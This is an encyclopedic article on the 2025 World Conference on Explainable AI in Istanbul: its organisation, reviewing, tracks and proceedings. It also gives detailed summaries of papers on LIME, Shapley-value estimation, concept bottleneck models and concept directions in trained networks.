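# The 2025 World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Istanbul

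## How the conference was organised, selected its papers and published them

The third World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or xAI 2025, met in Istanbul from 9 to 11 July 2025. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because engineers make most current systems with a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can simply read from those numbers why a neural network refused a loan application. One response is a post-hoc explanation, which researchers compute after training for a model that was not built to be understood. For the refused loan, it might be a set of scores in which the applicant's short employment history weighs most. The other response is a model that is interpretable by design, or ante-hoc, meaning that people can read its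 structure as the explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, the applicant's path through a few yes-or-no questions is the reason for the refusal. Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe what the model relies on, while an interpretable model has to stay simple enough for people to read. Some designs try to avoid having to keep the whole model simple. The ECAI 2025 tutorial *Explaining Vision and Language Models*, for example, counts as ante-hoc a class of neural networks with an intermediate layer of outputs that people can interpret.

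The World Conference has invited psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to submit papers since its first edition, alongside the technical work that general machine-learning conferences already publish much of. ISPR's *Call* (2023) for that edition, circulated by a society for research on how people experience media technology, advertised a track on interdisciplinary perspectives on the grounds that technical work alone gives too narrow a view of XAI. The subject extends well beyond computer science because an accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. A manifesto on "XAI 2.0", which won the 2025 best paper award of the journal *Information Fusion*, treats explainability as a socio-technical problem, in which explanations must be meaningful to real audiences and fit the setting where people use them, according to Leiden University's *eLaw co-authors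 award-winning article on Explainable AI 2.0* (2025). There is also legal pressure. The University of Malta, a partner of the 2024 conference, presented XAI as a way to help with problems identified in the European Union's AI Act. It also described a field that began with post-hoc methods and is now moving towards neuro-symbolic ones, which combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning.

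### The series and its organisers

The first edition took place in Lisbon on 26–28 July 2023. Longo alone edited its proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which contain 94 papers from 220 submissions in three volumes. The second took place on 17–19 July 2024 at the Mediterranean Conference Centre in Valletta, Malta. Its proceedings, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert, 2024), contain 95 papers from 204 submissions in four volumes. The Istanbul proceedings contain 96 papers from 224 submissions in five volumes.

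By these figures, the conference has barely grown. The number of papers rose by one a year, and the conference accepted 43% of submissions in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. There are more volumes mostly because each holds fewer papers, with about 31 per volume in 2023 and 19 in 2025.

Ute Schmid, Riccardo Guidotti of the University of Pisa and Luca Longo of Technological University Dublin edited the Istanbul volumes, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the call for the 2026 conference, the general chairs and programme chairs edit the proceedings. The organisers probably followed the same rule in 2025, in which case these three chaired the meeting or its programme committee. Longo is the only person who appears throughout the series. He edited all three sets of proceedings and, according to a message that Nakanishi sent to the Database Society of Japan, is one of the general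 chairs for 2026.

The proceedings records and participating institutes' notices do not give the keynote speakers, venue or attendance. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for research on machine learning and data, lists one talk, by Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, but does not label it a keynote. Samek spoke on SemanticLens, a method for inspecting the internal components of a network. This is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what each of those components computes. The Istanbul organisers defined XAI more broadly than *Explain AI Models*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The tutorial treats mechanistic interpretability as the work of a separate community and keeps the name XAI for research on which input features drive a decision.

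The best paper award went to Simon Letzgus, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon for XpertAI, a method for explaining models that predict a number, such as a price, rather than a category. According to BIFOLD's *XAI 2025*, which announced the prize, Montavon also sat on the steering committee and helped to run one of the themed tracks.

### From call to decision

The call that RC Trust (2025), a German research centre for trustworthy data science, circulated on 31 January 2025 sorted the subject into seven areas:

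- technical methods
- ethical considerations
- psychological notions and concepts
- social examinations
- legal and administrative considerations
- safety and security approaches
- applications

The organisers kept these areas for 2026, and that year's longer call indicates what they cover. The psychological area includes the contrastive nature of explanations (people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another) and ways of measuring an explanation's quality. The ethics area includes "dark patterns", designs that use an explanation to steer or mislead its reader. The legal area includes audits of opaque models and the harm that explainability itself might do. The technical area has by far the longest list of the seven.

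Authors could submit a full article of 12 to 24 pages or a short one of 8 to 12, including references, in the format of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. The organisers described these lengths as guidelines. Authors could not have the same work under review elsewhere. All submissions and reviews went through EasyChair, a web platform for running conferences.

In the first timetable, authors had to submit their articles by 15 February, and both the decisions and the final versions were due on 7 March, which left no time to act on the reviewers' comments. A later call, by Natali, in *[CfP] xAI25 Conference Special Track*, allowed a week for revisions, with articles due by 28 February, decisions on 19 March and final versions on 26 March. Reviewers bid for papers from 1 to 3 March, so they had about sixteen days to write their reports.

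The most detailed account of the reviewing comes from the 2026 call for papers, which GDR IASIS, a French research network, passed on to its members. At least two committee members read each article. They judge its originality, technical soundness, significance and clarity, and whether others could replicate the work. The organisers can reject a paper without full review if it is out of scope, incomplete or in the wrong format. The editors reserve the right to leave out an accepted paper if its authors ignore the reviewers' recommendations. Any submitting author with a doctorate may have to review for the conference. If the two-reader minimum already applied in 2025, the Istanbul committee produced at least 448 reviews in those sixteen days.

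The organisers' preface confirms that the smaller tracks in 2025 used single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote a paper but authors don't learn who reviewed it. The main track probably worked the same way. The 2026 conference also used single-blind review, but let authors hide their names. The choice matters more in a small field. Longo and Guidotti each co-wrote a paper in the second of the volumes they edited, and a steering committee member co-wrote the prize-winning paper. Such overlaps are ordinary at specialist conferences, and there is no sign that these papers were accepted more easily, but reviewers who can see the names know whose work they are judging.

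Springer describes the 96 accepted papers as "revised full papers", but some of them were probably short papers. Guidotti and colleagues chose 19 papers for the second volume. According to its contents list, fifteen of these run to between 23 and 26 pages, and the other four have 13 or 14. Several of the long papers exceed the 24-page limit by a page or two, so the four brief ones look like short papers that exceeded the 12-page limit by the same margin. Under the 2026 call, every accepted paper that its authors present, full or short, also gets a place in the proceedings. The 43% acceptance rate therefore most likely covers both kinds, with fewer than 96 full papers among those accepted. If the other volumes had the same mix, about twenty of the papers would be short, though one volume is a small sample for this estimate.

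### Special tracks

Part of the programme came from special tracks, which are themed calls for papers within the main conference, run by their own organisers rather than the central committee. A group of researchers proposes a theme and, once the conference has accepted it, advertises for papers among its own contacts. Papers submitted to a track have the same deadlines and page limits as all others. Under the 2026 rules, authors choose a track by selecting its name from the list of topics in EasyChair.

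Natali's call was for one of these tracks, on explainable and interactive hybrid decision making, in which a person and a model reach a decision together. One of its themes was learning to defer, where a model learns which cases to settle itself and which to hand to a human expert. A related theme was learning to reject, where the model gives no answer if it is too likely to be wrong. In both settings, unlike in the loan example, the explanation has to help the expert understand why the model passed on a case and how far to trust it on the cases it kept. The organisers also asked for studies of automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong, and for ways of showing users a model's uncertainty. The call drew enough papers for the editors to give hybrid decision making its own section in the fifth volume.

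Another track dealt with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model then composes an answer from the results. In a variant called Graph-RAG, the program searches a graph, which is a network of linked facts. According to the University of Malta's notice of the track, such systems are hard to explain because an answer can depend on several steps of retrieval and on how the model combined the results. For example, if one document names a company's owner and another names the owner's home town, an answer about the town rests on both documents and the link between them. A good explanation would show all of that without overwhelming the reader with evidence. The organisers wanted methods for tracing an answer to its sources, measures of whether such explanations are clear and factually accurate, and algorithms that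 can handle very large graphs.

The section titles in the proceedings are an uncertain guide to which tracks drew papers, because the editors sorted papers into sections after acceptance. No section is named after the track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but work on RAG would fit in the third volume's section "Generative AI meets explainable AI". The track "Actionable Explainable AI", which Montavon co-organised, shares a section with rule-based systems, and no section is named after the track "Debugging and improving models with XAI".

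### Late-breaking work, demos and the doctoral consortium

On the second and third days, the conference also included work that was not ready for the main proceedings. In *Preface*, Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2025) count 32 late-breaking papers, seven demos and 14 doctoral proposals. Late-breaking work is research in progress: early results, system prototypes, industry showcases or projects that have just begun. Its authors presented it on posters. Demo presenters needed a system they had already built and tested, either a research prototype or a commercial product, and each had a stand where visitors could see it. More than forty reviewers served on the committee for late-breaking work and demos. The chairs published only the number of accepted submissions, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rates.

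The doctoral consortium let PhD students present their work to researchers other than their supervisors. It had three thematic sessions, each opening with four or five short talks. Each student described the main idea of the thesis, the planned methods and any early results, then took questions and suggestions from mentors and fellow students. After each block of talks, participants split into small groups for informal mentoring. Biecek and colleagues recall conversations about how to refine a research question, how to balance depth and breadth in a dissertation, where to publish, and career decisions.

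There were nine mentors for the 14 accepted proposals. They included Guidotti and Montavon, as well as Sebastian Lapuschkin and Christin Seifert, who had both edited the Valletta proceedings with Longo.

### Two sets of proceedings

The main papers appeared with Springer in its series Communications in Computer and Information Science (CCIS), in five volumes with four sections each.

| Volume | CCIS number | Sections |
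|---|---|---|
| Part I | 2576 | Concept-based explainable AI; human-centred explainability; explainability, privacy and fairness in trustworthy AI; healthcare |
| Part II | 2577 | Rule-based systems and actionable explainable AI; feature importance; new post-hoc and ante-hoc approaches; scientific discovery |
| Part III | 2578 | Generative AI meets explainable AI; intrinsically interpretable explainable AI; benchmarking and evaluation measures; representational alignment |
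| Part IV | 2579 | Computer vision; counterfactuals; sequential decision making; finance and legal frameworks |
| Part V | 2580 | Applications; human-centred XAI and argumentation; explainable and interactive hybrid decision making; uncertainty |

Some sections group papers by method, others by field of use or by the kind of question asked. Human-centred work appears in both the first and fifth volumes, and papers on interpretability by design could fit in the second or the third, so a reader who wants everything on one subject has to look in several places.

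The organisers had announced publication for September or October 2025, but the volumes are dated 2026. OAPEN, a library of open-access books based in The Hague, had added the fourth volume to its collection by 28 November 2025. Anyone may read the volumes free of charge and reuse their contents with credit, under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0). OAPEN lists Poetic Evolution LDA, a company in Portugal, as the funder. The whole set is open access, unlike the previous year's Valletta volumes, to which Springer held an exclusive licence. The 2026 call offers open access only to individual authors who pay Springer a fee.

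Springer's description of the proceedings wrongly assigns the papers to the "Second World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, xAI 2025", although the title of every volume has "Third". The wording closely resembles the description of the Valletta volumes, so someone probably reused that text without updating the number. Library catalogues have copied the description, including the mistake.

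The late-breaking papers, demos and doctoral proposals went to a different publisher, CEUR Workshop Proceedings, which puts such collections online for free. *Joint Proceedings of the xAI 2025 Late-breaking Work, Demos and Doctoral Consortium* (Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2025) is its volume 4017. Longo submitted the collection on 13 August 2025, and CEUR put it online on 27 August, less than seven weeks after the conference closed and before the publication window the organisers had announced for the main papers.

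### Fortaleza and after

The fourth edition, the first in the Americas, took place in Fortaleza, Brazil. *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from ATB, an agricultural research institute in Potsdam, lists the dates as 1–3 July 2026. Longo also hoped for more papers from Asia, and Nakanishi, who had a paper in the Istanbul proceedings, passed on that request when forwarding the call for papers to colleagues in Japan.

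The organisers raised the minimum length of a full article to 14 pages and set the range for short ones at 10 to 14. Each author could make at most four submissions to the main track. A language model could not count as an author, and people who used one to help them write took full responsibility for the text. The timetable moved forward by about four weeks, with articles due on 1 February and decisions on 22 February.

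Special tracks became "special sessions", and the conference accepted 18 of them, according to ADAPT (2026), an Irish research centre whose member Ruairi O'Reilly chaired them. O'Reilly also led the healthcare session, where subjects included ultrasound images, cervical cell samples and the detection of pain in newborn babies. At least one theme carried over from Istanbul, that of agents that make a series of decisions over time. It had a section in the 2025 proceedings, and Asadi (2025), in *CFP*, invited papers for a second edition of the session.

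According to the call, the Springer volumes were scheduled for September or October 2026. The institutes that reported on the Fortaleza conference do not give the number of papers, or a date or place for a 2027 edition.

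## Papers on which input features drive a prediction

The scores for the refused loan are an example of feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. The two standard methods, LIME and Shapley values, change the input many times and record how the prediction changes, without examining the model's internals. Five papers in the second volume of the Istanbul proceedings deal with how much computation these methods need, how reliable they are, or what researchers can build from their results.

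### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The idea is that a model too complicated to understand as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to that small region. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

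1. Divide the input into features that a person can recognise. These are columns in a table, words in a text, or patches of neighbouring pixels in an image.
2. Make many perturbed copies of the input, each with a random selection of features replaced. The program might delete a word, turn a patch grey or put another value in a column.
3. Query the model for its prediction on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The standard weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D² is simply the number of replaced features and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
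5. Fit a linear model to the predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

If the lender's model approves most copies in which the program has replaced the applicant's short employment history, and refuses most of the others, the employment column gets a large coefficient against approval. The user has to choose the replacement values, the number of copies and σ, and any of these choices can change the scores.

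### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In feature attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added.

Write v(S) for the model's output when it has only the features in the set S, which game theorists call a coalition. Take two features with v(none) = 0, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 20 and v(both) = 40. There are two possible orders:

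| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 2, then 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

The features are worth 10 more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, and the Shapley values split that extra 10 equally. For n features, the value of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

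where N is the set of all features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. No other formula meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), features that contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of their scores.

An exact calculation is difficult because it requires computing v for every coalition. Each feature is either in or out, so n features have 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Each v(S) also takes a lot of computation. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the program has to average the predictions over many possible values of the absent features.

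KernelSHAP, the most widely used shortcut, turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for a base value φ₀ and feature scores such that, for every coalition, the base value plus the scores of its members comes as close as possible to v(S). The squared errors have the weights

$$k(n,|S|)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

These are infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match those two exactly. In the example above, the scores must therefore add up to 40, and the errors against 10 and 20 count equally. The best fit is 15 and 25, each off by 5, which is the same answer as before. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all coalitions and an estimate if it uses a random sample of them. Every sampled coalition helps to estimate every feature's score.

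KernelSHAP thus resembles LIME, since both fit a linear surrogate to perturbed inputs. The main difference is that KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions of features. With ten features, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

### Getting Shapley values from fewer evaluations

KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random and weights each one by the number of times it was drawn. Two coalitions of the same size should have the same weight, but by chance one may be drawn three times and the other once. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, remove this noise without evaluating more coalitions. They replace each count with its expected value, given that the coalition was drawn at least once. If a coalition has probability p of coming up in each of L draws, its new weight is proportional to p/(1 − (1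 − p)ᴸ). Using p alone would be simpler but gave poor results, because it ignores that coalitions outside the sample have no weight.

They combined this with paired sampling, in which each coalition is sampled together with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. In doing so, they noticed that SHAP, the popular Python library for these calculations, doesn't pair coalitions that contain exactly half the features. They could not tell whether its programmers intended this.

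Olsen and Jullum tested the changes on simulated data with ten and twenty features, and on a model that predicts the quality of Portuguese red wines from eleven chemical measurements. In each case they compared the estimates with values computed from all coalitions. Their best version needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library for the same average error, and 50% to 95% fewer than plain random sampling. Running time falls about as much, since evaluating coalitions takes most of it. For three wines they examined individually, 100 to 200 of the 2,048 coalitions gave scores close to the full calculation, but a low average error over all 99 test wines required about 800 coalitions. The evidence is experimental, and they have no proof that their weights are the best possible.

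Many users want to know only which few features matter most. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, therefore look for the k features with the highest Shapley values rather than estimating every value precisely. The ranking of two features depends on the difference between their estimates. The variance of that difference is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2Cov(i, j), so it shrinks when the errors in the two estimates rise and fall together. Their method, CMCS, encourages this by measuring all features against the same random coalition. For each feature, it computes the output with that feature present minus the output with it absent, leaving the rest of the coalition unchanged. For n features, one round takes n + 1 evaluations, whereas measuring each contribution separately takes 2n. Two extensions, Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K, concentrate on features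 near the border of the top k.

The tests used ten prediction tasks, including income, credit risk, images and film reviews, with 10 to 20 features each. The clearest support for the idea comes from a comparison with ApproShapley, an older sampling method that uses its evaluations about as efficiently as CMCS. ApproShapley estimated the values slightly better, but CMCS was much better at finding the top features. Results against stronger competitors were mixed. When looking for the top three features, Greedy CMCS was mostly level with KernelSHAP, but it did worse than Stratified SVARM at explaining a model's overall accuracy.

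CMCS@K did best when the researchers required 99% confidence that the five chosen features were correct to within a very small error. It then needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than the previous method offering such a guarantee. However, in six of the ten tasks it still used more evaluations than computing every coalition once would have taken. On one task with 14 features, it averaged 30,995 evaluations, although there are only 16,384 coalitions. With the guarantee, CMCS@K saves work mainly when there are more features. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it needed 16,437 evaluations instead of more than a million. CMCS@K also selects the highest values rather than the largest in magnitude, so it can miss a feature that strongly lowers a prediction. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave that case to future work.

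### The many versions of LIME

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper, and many researchers had published their own versions of LIME. Knab and colleagues sort 48 of these by which step of the method they change and which of five problems they address. Many versions address more than one problem.

| Problem | What goes wrong | One response |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The copies do not represent the model's behaviour near the input | LSLIME searches for the nearest point where the prediction changes and samples there |
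| Fidelity | The surrogate imitates the model badly | LIMEtree fits regression trees instead of a linear model |
| Interpretability | Users cannot make sense of the features or scores | audioLIME splits music into sources, such as vocals and drums, that users can listen to |
| Stability | Repeated runs give different scores | S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable result needs |
| Efficiency | The explanation takes too long | Attention-LIME uses the model's own attention weights to narrow down the words to test |

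Fixing one problem can worsen another. Extra copies, for example, make the scores more stable but take longer to process. The survey helps users find versions that suit a type of data or address a known weakness, but it can't show which works best. About half have no public code, and many of their inventors compared them only with the original LIME. Those who also compared theirs with a newer version often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because the code for those two was available.

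The same problems occur with language models. According to *RoPE-LIME* (2026), LIME-style methods for generated text must query the model again for every perturbation, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. A small change to the prompt can also completely change the answer, which makes the scores noisy.

### Perturbed inputs that resemble no real data

The main objection to these methods is that the perturbed copies may be unlike anything in the training data, as with a portrait that has half its patches blacked out. The model has not been trained to handle such inputs sensibly, so the resulting score may describe behaviour that never occurs in real use. Shapley values have the same weakness if the program fills in absent features without regard to the others, for example by giving a 20-year-old applicant thirty years of employment. Olsen and Jullum avoid this by averaging only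 over values that are plausible given the known features. This requires a model of how the features depend on each other, and most software ignores these dependencies, which takes less computation. According to *SensX*, the choice of fill-in data can substantially alter KernelSHAP's scores.

In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) replace LIME's crude perturbations with realistic images from a generative model. They tried a normalizing flow and a diffusion model. The flow converts an image into a list of numbers and back without loss, so they could mix a portrait's numbers with random ones and convert the result into a new face. The diffusion model adds noise to the portrait and then removes it with some randomness, which also produces a different face. Earlier work, including *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), had used generative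 models to fill in only the missing patches. POMELO lets the whole image change, so features that go together, such as hair on both sides of a face, can change together. A patch can now change partially, so POMELO gives each one a number between 0 and 1 for how much of it has stayed the same, then fits the linear surrogate to those numbers.

Ademi and colleagues ran their test on a network that classifies hair colour in celebrity portraits. They measured how far each set of perturbed images lay from the training data. Real portraits outside the training set scored 413. The flow scored 398 and the diffusion model 415, so both were about as close as real portraits. Blacked-out portraits scored 717, further away than photographs from a dataset of entirely different subjects (640). Blacking out patches also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", an example of the behaviour described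 in the objection. Filling each patch with its own average colour is much simpler than using a flow or diffusion model and scored nearly as well, at 423, but these copies did not combine closeness to the original with enough variety in the classifier's responses.

POMELO therefore largely solves the problem of unrealistic inputs, at least for these portraits. It is less clear whether its scores better match what the model relies on. The flow version's scores overlapped best with the areas that people had marked as hair, but a classifier may rely on other areas. The researchers also deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction changed. Each method tended to do best when they replaced the deleted pixels in the same way as that method's own perturbations, so they drew no firm conclusion. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for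 Feature Importance Explanations* had already raised the problem of unrealistic inputs for tests of this kind, because they also give the model inputs with features removed.

Realistic perturbations also make it hard to separate features that always occur together. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, the generator would always change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both even if the classifier used only hair. Ademi and colleagues regard this as useful for finding spurious correlations, and accept that their method explains the model and its data together. Explaining the model alone may require unrealistic inputs, because only they can vary such features separately. POMELO also needs the model's training data or similar data. It takes about 5 seconds per 1,000 images with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 for ordinary LIME.

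In a later paper, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), Li and Ting argue that the field had never formally defined what an attribution should measure. They propose a definition and a method, DFAX, which explains predictions directly from the distribution of the data.

### From single predictions to rules for a whole model

LIME and KernelSHAP scores explain one prediction at a time, which is little help to someone who has to judge a model as a whole. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines many such explanations into a short list of rules. For each class, the program takes the inputs that the model assigns to that class and records which features a method such as LIME scores as important for each input. It then finds combinations of features that are often important together. For each combination, it draws the smallest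 box around the relevant inputs, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If the box contains too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree divides it. Finally, the program selects a few boxes that together cover as many of the class's inputs as possible, and each of these boxes becomes a rule.

Equally accurate models can reach the same predictions for different reasons, so the researchers trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all. CFIRE could use scores from LIME, KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients (which needs access to the network's internal calculations), and it kept whichever rules best matched the network's predictions. A method failed on a network if a class had no rule or the rules did no better than chance. CFIRE failed on 13 networks, while Anchors, a rule-based method by the inventors of LIME, failed on 564 when limited to about the same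 number of rules. Without that limit, Anchors failed on only 65 and matched the networks better than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. It was also much slower, taking about two hours on a spam dataset where CFIRE took three minutes. CFIRE's weakness was that its rules left many inputs unexplained on some datasets with more than two classes.

Rules that match a model's predictions well may not give the model's reasons. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, CFIRE produced two sets of rules with nearly the same accuracy. The rules built from LIME scores used a recent last donation as a sign that someone would donate again. Those built from Integrated Gradients used the time since the last donation only to identify people who would not. Either at least one set misdescribes how the network uses that feature or both describe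 it only in part, and comparing their accuracy doesn't show which is the case.

Rules for different classes can also overlap. In the LIME version, a person can meet the conditions for both donating and not donating, and CFIRE then uses whichever rule has been more accurate. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) reports that such conflicts can be common even when the rules predict the model's output very well, and adds a pruning step to reduce them.

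## Papers on concepts, internal representations and language models

A feature-attribution heatmap can accurately show that the pixels on a parrot's chest mattered to a classifier, but not whether the classifier responded to the colour of the feathers, their texture or the shape of the body. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) give this as the main reason why researchers turned to concept-based explanations, which use properties people recognise, such as "striped" or "red breast". Their survey also lists technical failures of feature attribution, such as heatmaps that barely changed after researchers replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones.

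Concepts also take work to define. In the most direct approach, people choose the concepts and label many examples of each. Other methods group similar examples automatically, but then someone has to work out what each group has in common.

The Istanbul conference had a special track on the subject, which Poeta helped to organise, according to the page for a tutorial at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. The first volume of the proceedings, edited by Guidotti and colleagues, opens with five papers on concepts.

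### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks in sequence, and the second receives only the output of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a list of concepts and label every training image for each one, such as "red breast: yes" and "blue feathers: no".
2. The first network, the concept encoder, learns to turn an image into one score between 0 and 1 for each concept.
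3. The second network, usually a small one, learns to compute the label from those scores alone.
4. When the model is in use, a person who notices a wrong score can replace it, and the second network computes the label again.

*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a red-breasted parrot. If the encoder misses the red breast, the model may name the wrong bird. A user may be able to correct the label by setting the score for "red breast" to 1. The correction takes full effect because the second network, which predicts the label, receives no other information about the breast. Such a model is only partly interpretable by design, because people can follow the step from concepts to label but the encoder is still opaque.

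The bottleneck can also make the model less accurate, because the second network has no access to anything the concepts leave out. De Santis and colleagues measured this on five tasks. All models scored between 97% and 99% at telling odd digits from even ones. The accuracies on the other four, in per cent, were:

| Model | Sums of two digits | Celebrity portraits | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews |
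|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.6 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, one layer after the concepts | 44.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 87.3 |
| Concept bottleneck, two layers after the concepts | 68.6 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 69.8 | 64.5 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| V-CEM | 73.1 | 64.5 | 79.6 | 87.9 |

For the sums, the two digits determine the answer, and a second layer was enough to close the gap. For the portraits, the models had to predict wavy hair, black hair and whether the person was male from seven concepts such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". None of the seven describes the hair on a person's head, so extra layers hardly helped.

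An earlier paper, *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), introduced the CEM, which widens the bottleneck. For each concept it passes on an embedding, a list of numbers (16 in these tests) that depends on both the concept score and the image. The embedding can carry details that a single score can't, and the table shows that this restores the lost accuracy. Even after a person corrects a score, the embedding still contains information from the image, so a CEM can withstand a few wrong corrections without losing much accuracy. But if the image is badly distorted, that information can outweigh a valid correction.

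V-CEM, the model presented in Istanbul, is meant to keep the embeddings but let corrections override the image. During training, it learns two reference points for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{k}L_c+\lambda_t L_t+\lambda_p L_p$$

where L_c is the error on the k concepts, L_t is the error on the label, and L_p grows as embeddings move away from the matching reference point. With λₚ = 0, the model behaves like a CEM. As λₚ increases, it becomes more like an ordinary bottleneck model. De Santis and colleagues chose 0.05. When a user corrects a concept, the program replaces the whole embedding with the reference point, which contains nothing from the image.

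To test this, they mixed random noise into the inputs and then corrected a growing share of the wrong concepts. The CEM's accuracy hardly improved, while V-CEM responded to the corrections about as well as the ordinary bottleneck models. They also measured how tightly the embeddings cluster into "present" and "absent" groups, on a scale where 1 is best. V-CEM scored 0.98 on odd and even digits. On the portraits, where the bottleneck reduced accuracy the most, it scored only 0.41, closer to the CEM's 0.32 than to the one-layer bottleneck model's 0.73.

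De Santis and colleagues distorted inputs only with random noise, a crude substitute for the changes that occur in use, such as a new camera or an unfamiliar species. V-CEM also cannot flag unusual inputs, so users must themselves find the cases that need correcting. A correct intervention does not always help, since replacing wrong concept scores with the true ones slightly lowered the accuracy of the ordinary bottleneck models on undistorted portraits and restaurant reviews.

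### Concepts as directions in a trained network

Developers have to build a bottleneck into a model before training it. In a network that is already trained, researchers can look for a concept in the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce for a given input. One layer's activations place each image at a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If portraits with beards tend to lie on one side of those without, the direction from the beardless group to the bearded group represents "beard" and is called a concept activation vector.

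Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, find a concept's direction with a least-squares fit. For a concept that is either present or absent, the fit gives each unit half the difference between its mean activation with the concept and without it. Researchers can then add the direction to an image's activations to insert the concept, or subtract it to remove the concept.

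In a concept bottleneck model, the predicted label has to depend on the concept scores. A concept direction found after training only shows that the activations differ when the concept is present, and the network may not use that difference in its prediction.

Concepts that often occur together cause a further problem. Most celebrities photographed in neckties are men, and some of them have moustaches, so the average necktie portrait also differs from the rest in facial hair. The "necktie" direction then partly means "moustache". Erogullari and colleagues try to separate the concepts by fitting all the directions together and minimising

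$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the least-squares error. The second is a penalty, in which each row of C is one concept's direction and CCᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of directions. The penalty is zero when all directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

They tested the method on two image networks, using celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes and computer-generated birds. They had generated the birds so that 70% of those with a given beak had a particular tail. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were at or near right angles to each other. On average, the directions separated images with and without a concept almost as well as before, although separation improved for "pale skin" and got worse for "young". When α was very large, the directions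 stopped matching their concepts.

Two further tests show why the separation matters. In sample images from the first, adding the original "necktie" direction in an image generator also gave people moustaches and glasses, whereas the new direction added only the necktie. The second test measured accuracy. Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to treat the stamp as a sign of blond hair. They also made a white box common in the stamped images. Subtracting the original "timestamp" direction helped slightly when every test portrait had a stamp, but considerably lowered accuracy on clean portraits because it removed other information too. When they subtracted the new direction instead, the network did well on both stamped and clean portraits.

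The timestamp result is good evidence that the new direction isolates something the network uses. It is less clear that the directions for every pair of concepts should be at right angles. Smiling raises the cheeks, for example, so a network might represent "smiling" and "high cheekbones" partly with the same units. If the method separates those two directions, it could describe a distinction that is absent from the network. A variant of the method lets users choose which pairs to separate more strictly.

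### Several objects in one image

*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (Khajuria, Dias and colleagues, 2024) examines vision encoders, networks that turn an image into numbers for other programs to use. Most of the encoders in the study are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a token, a list of numbers. The tokens exchange information in every layer. An extra token, the CLS token, summarises the whole image, and other programs often use only that one. The study tested whether the tokens keep information about different objects separate.

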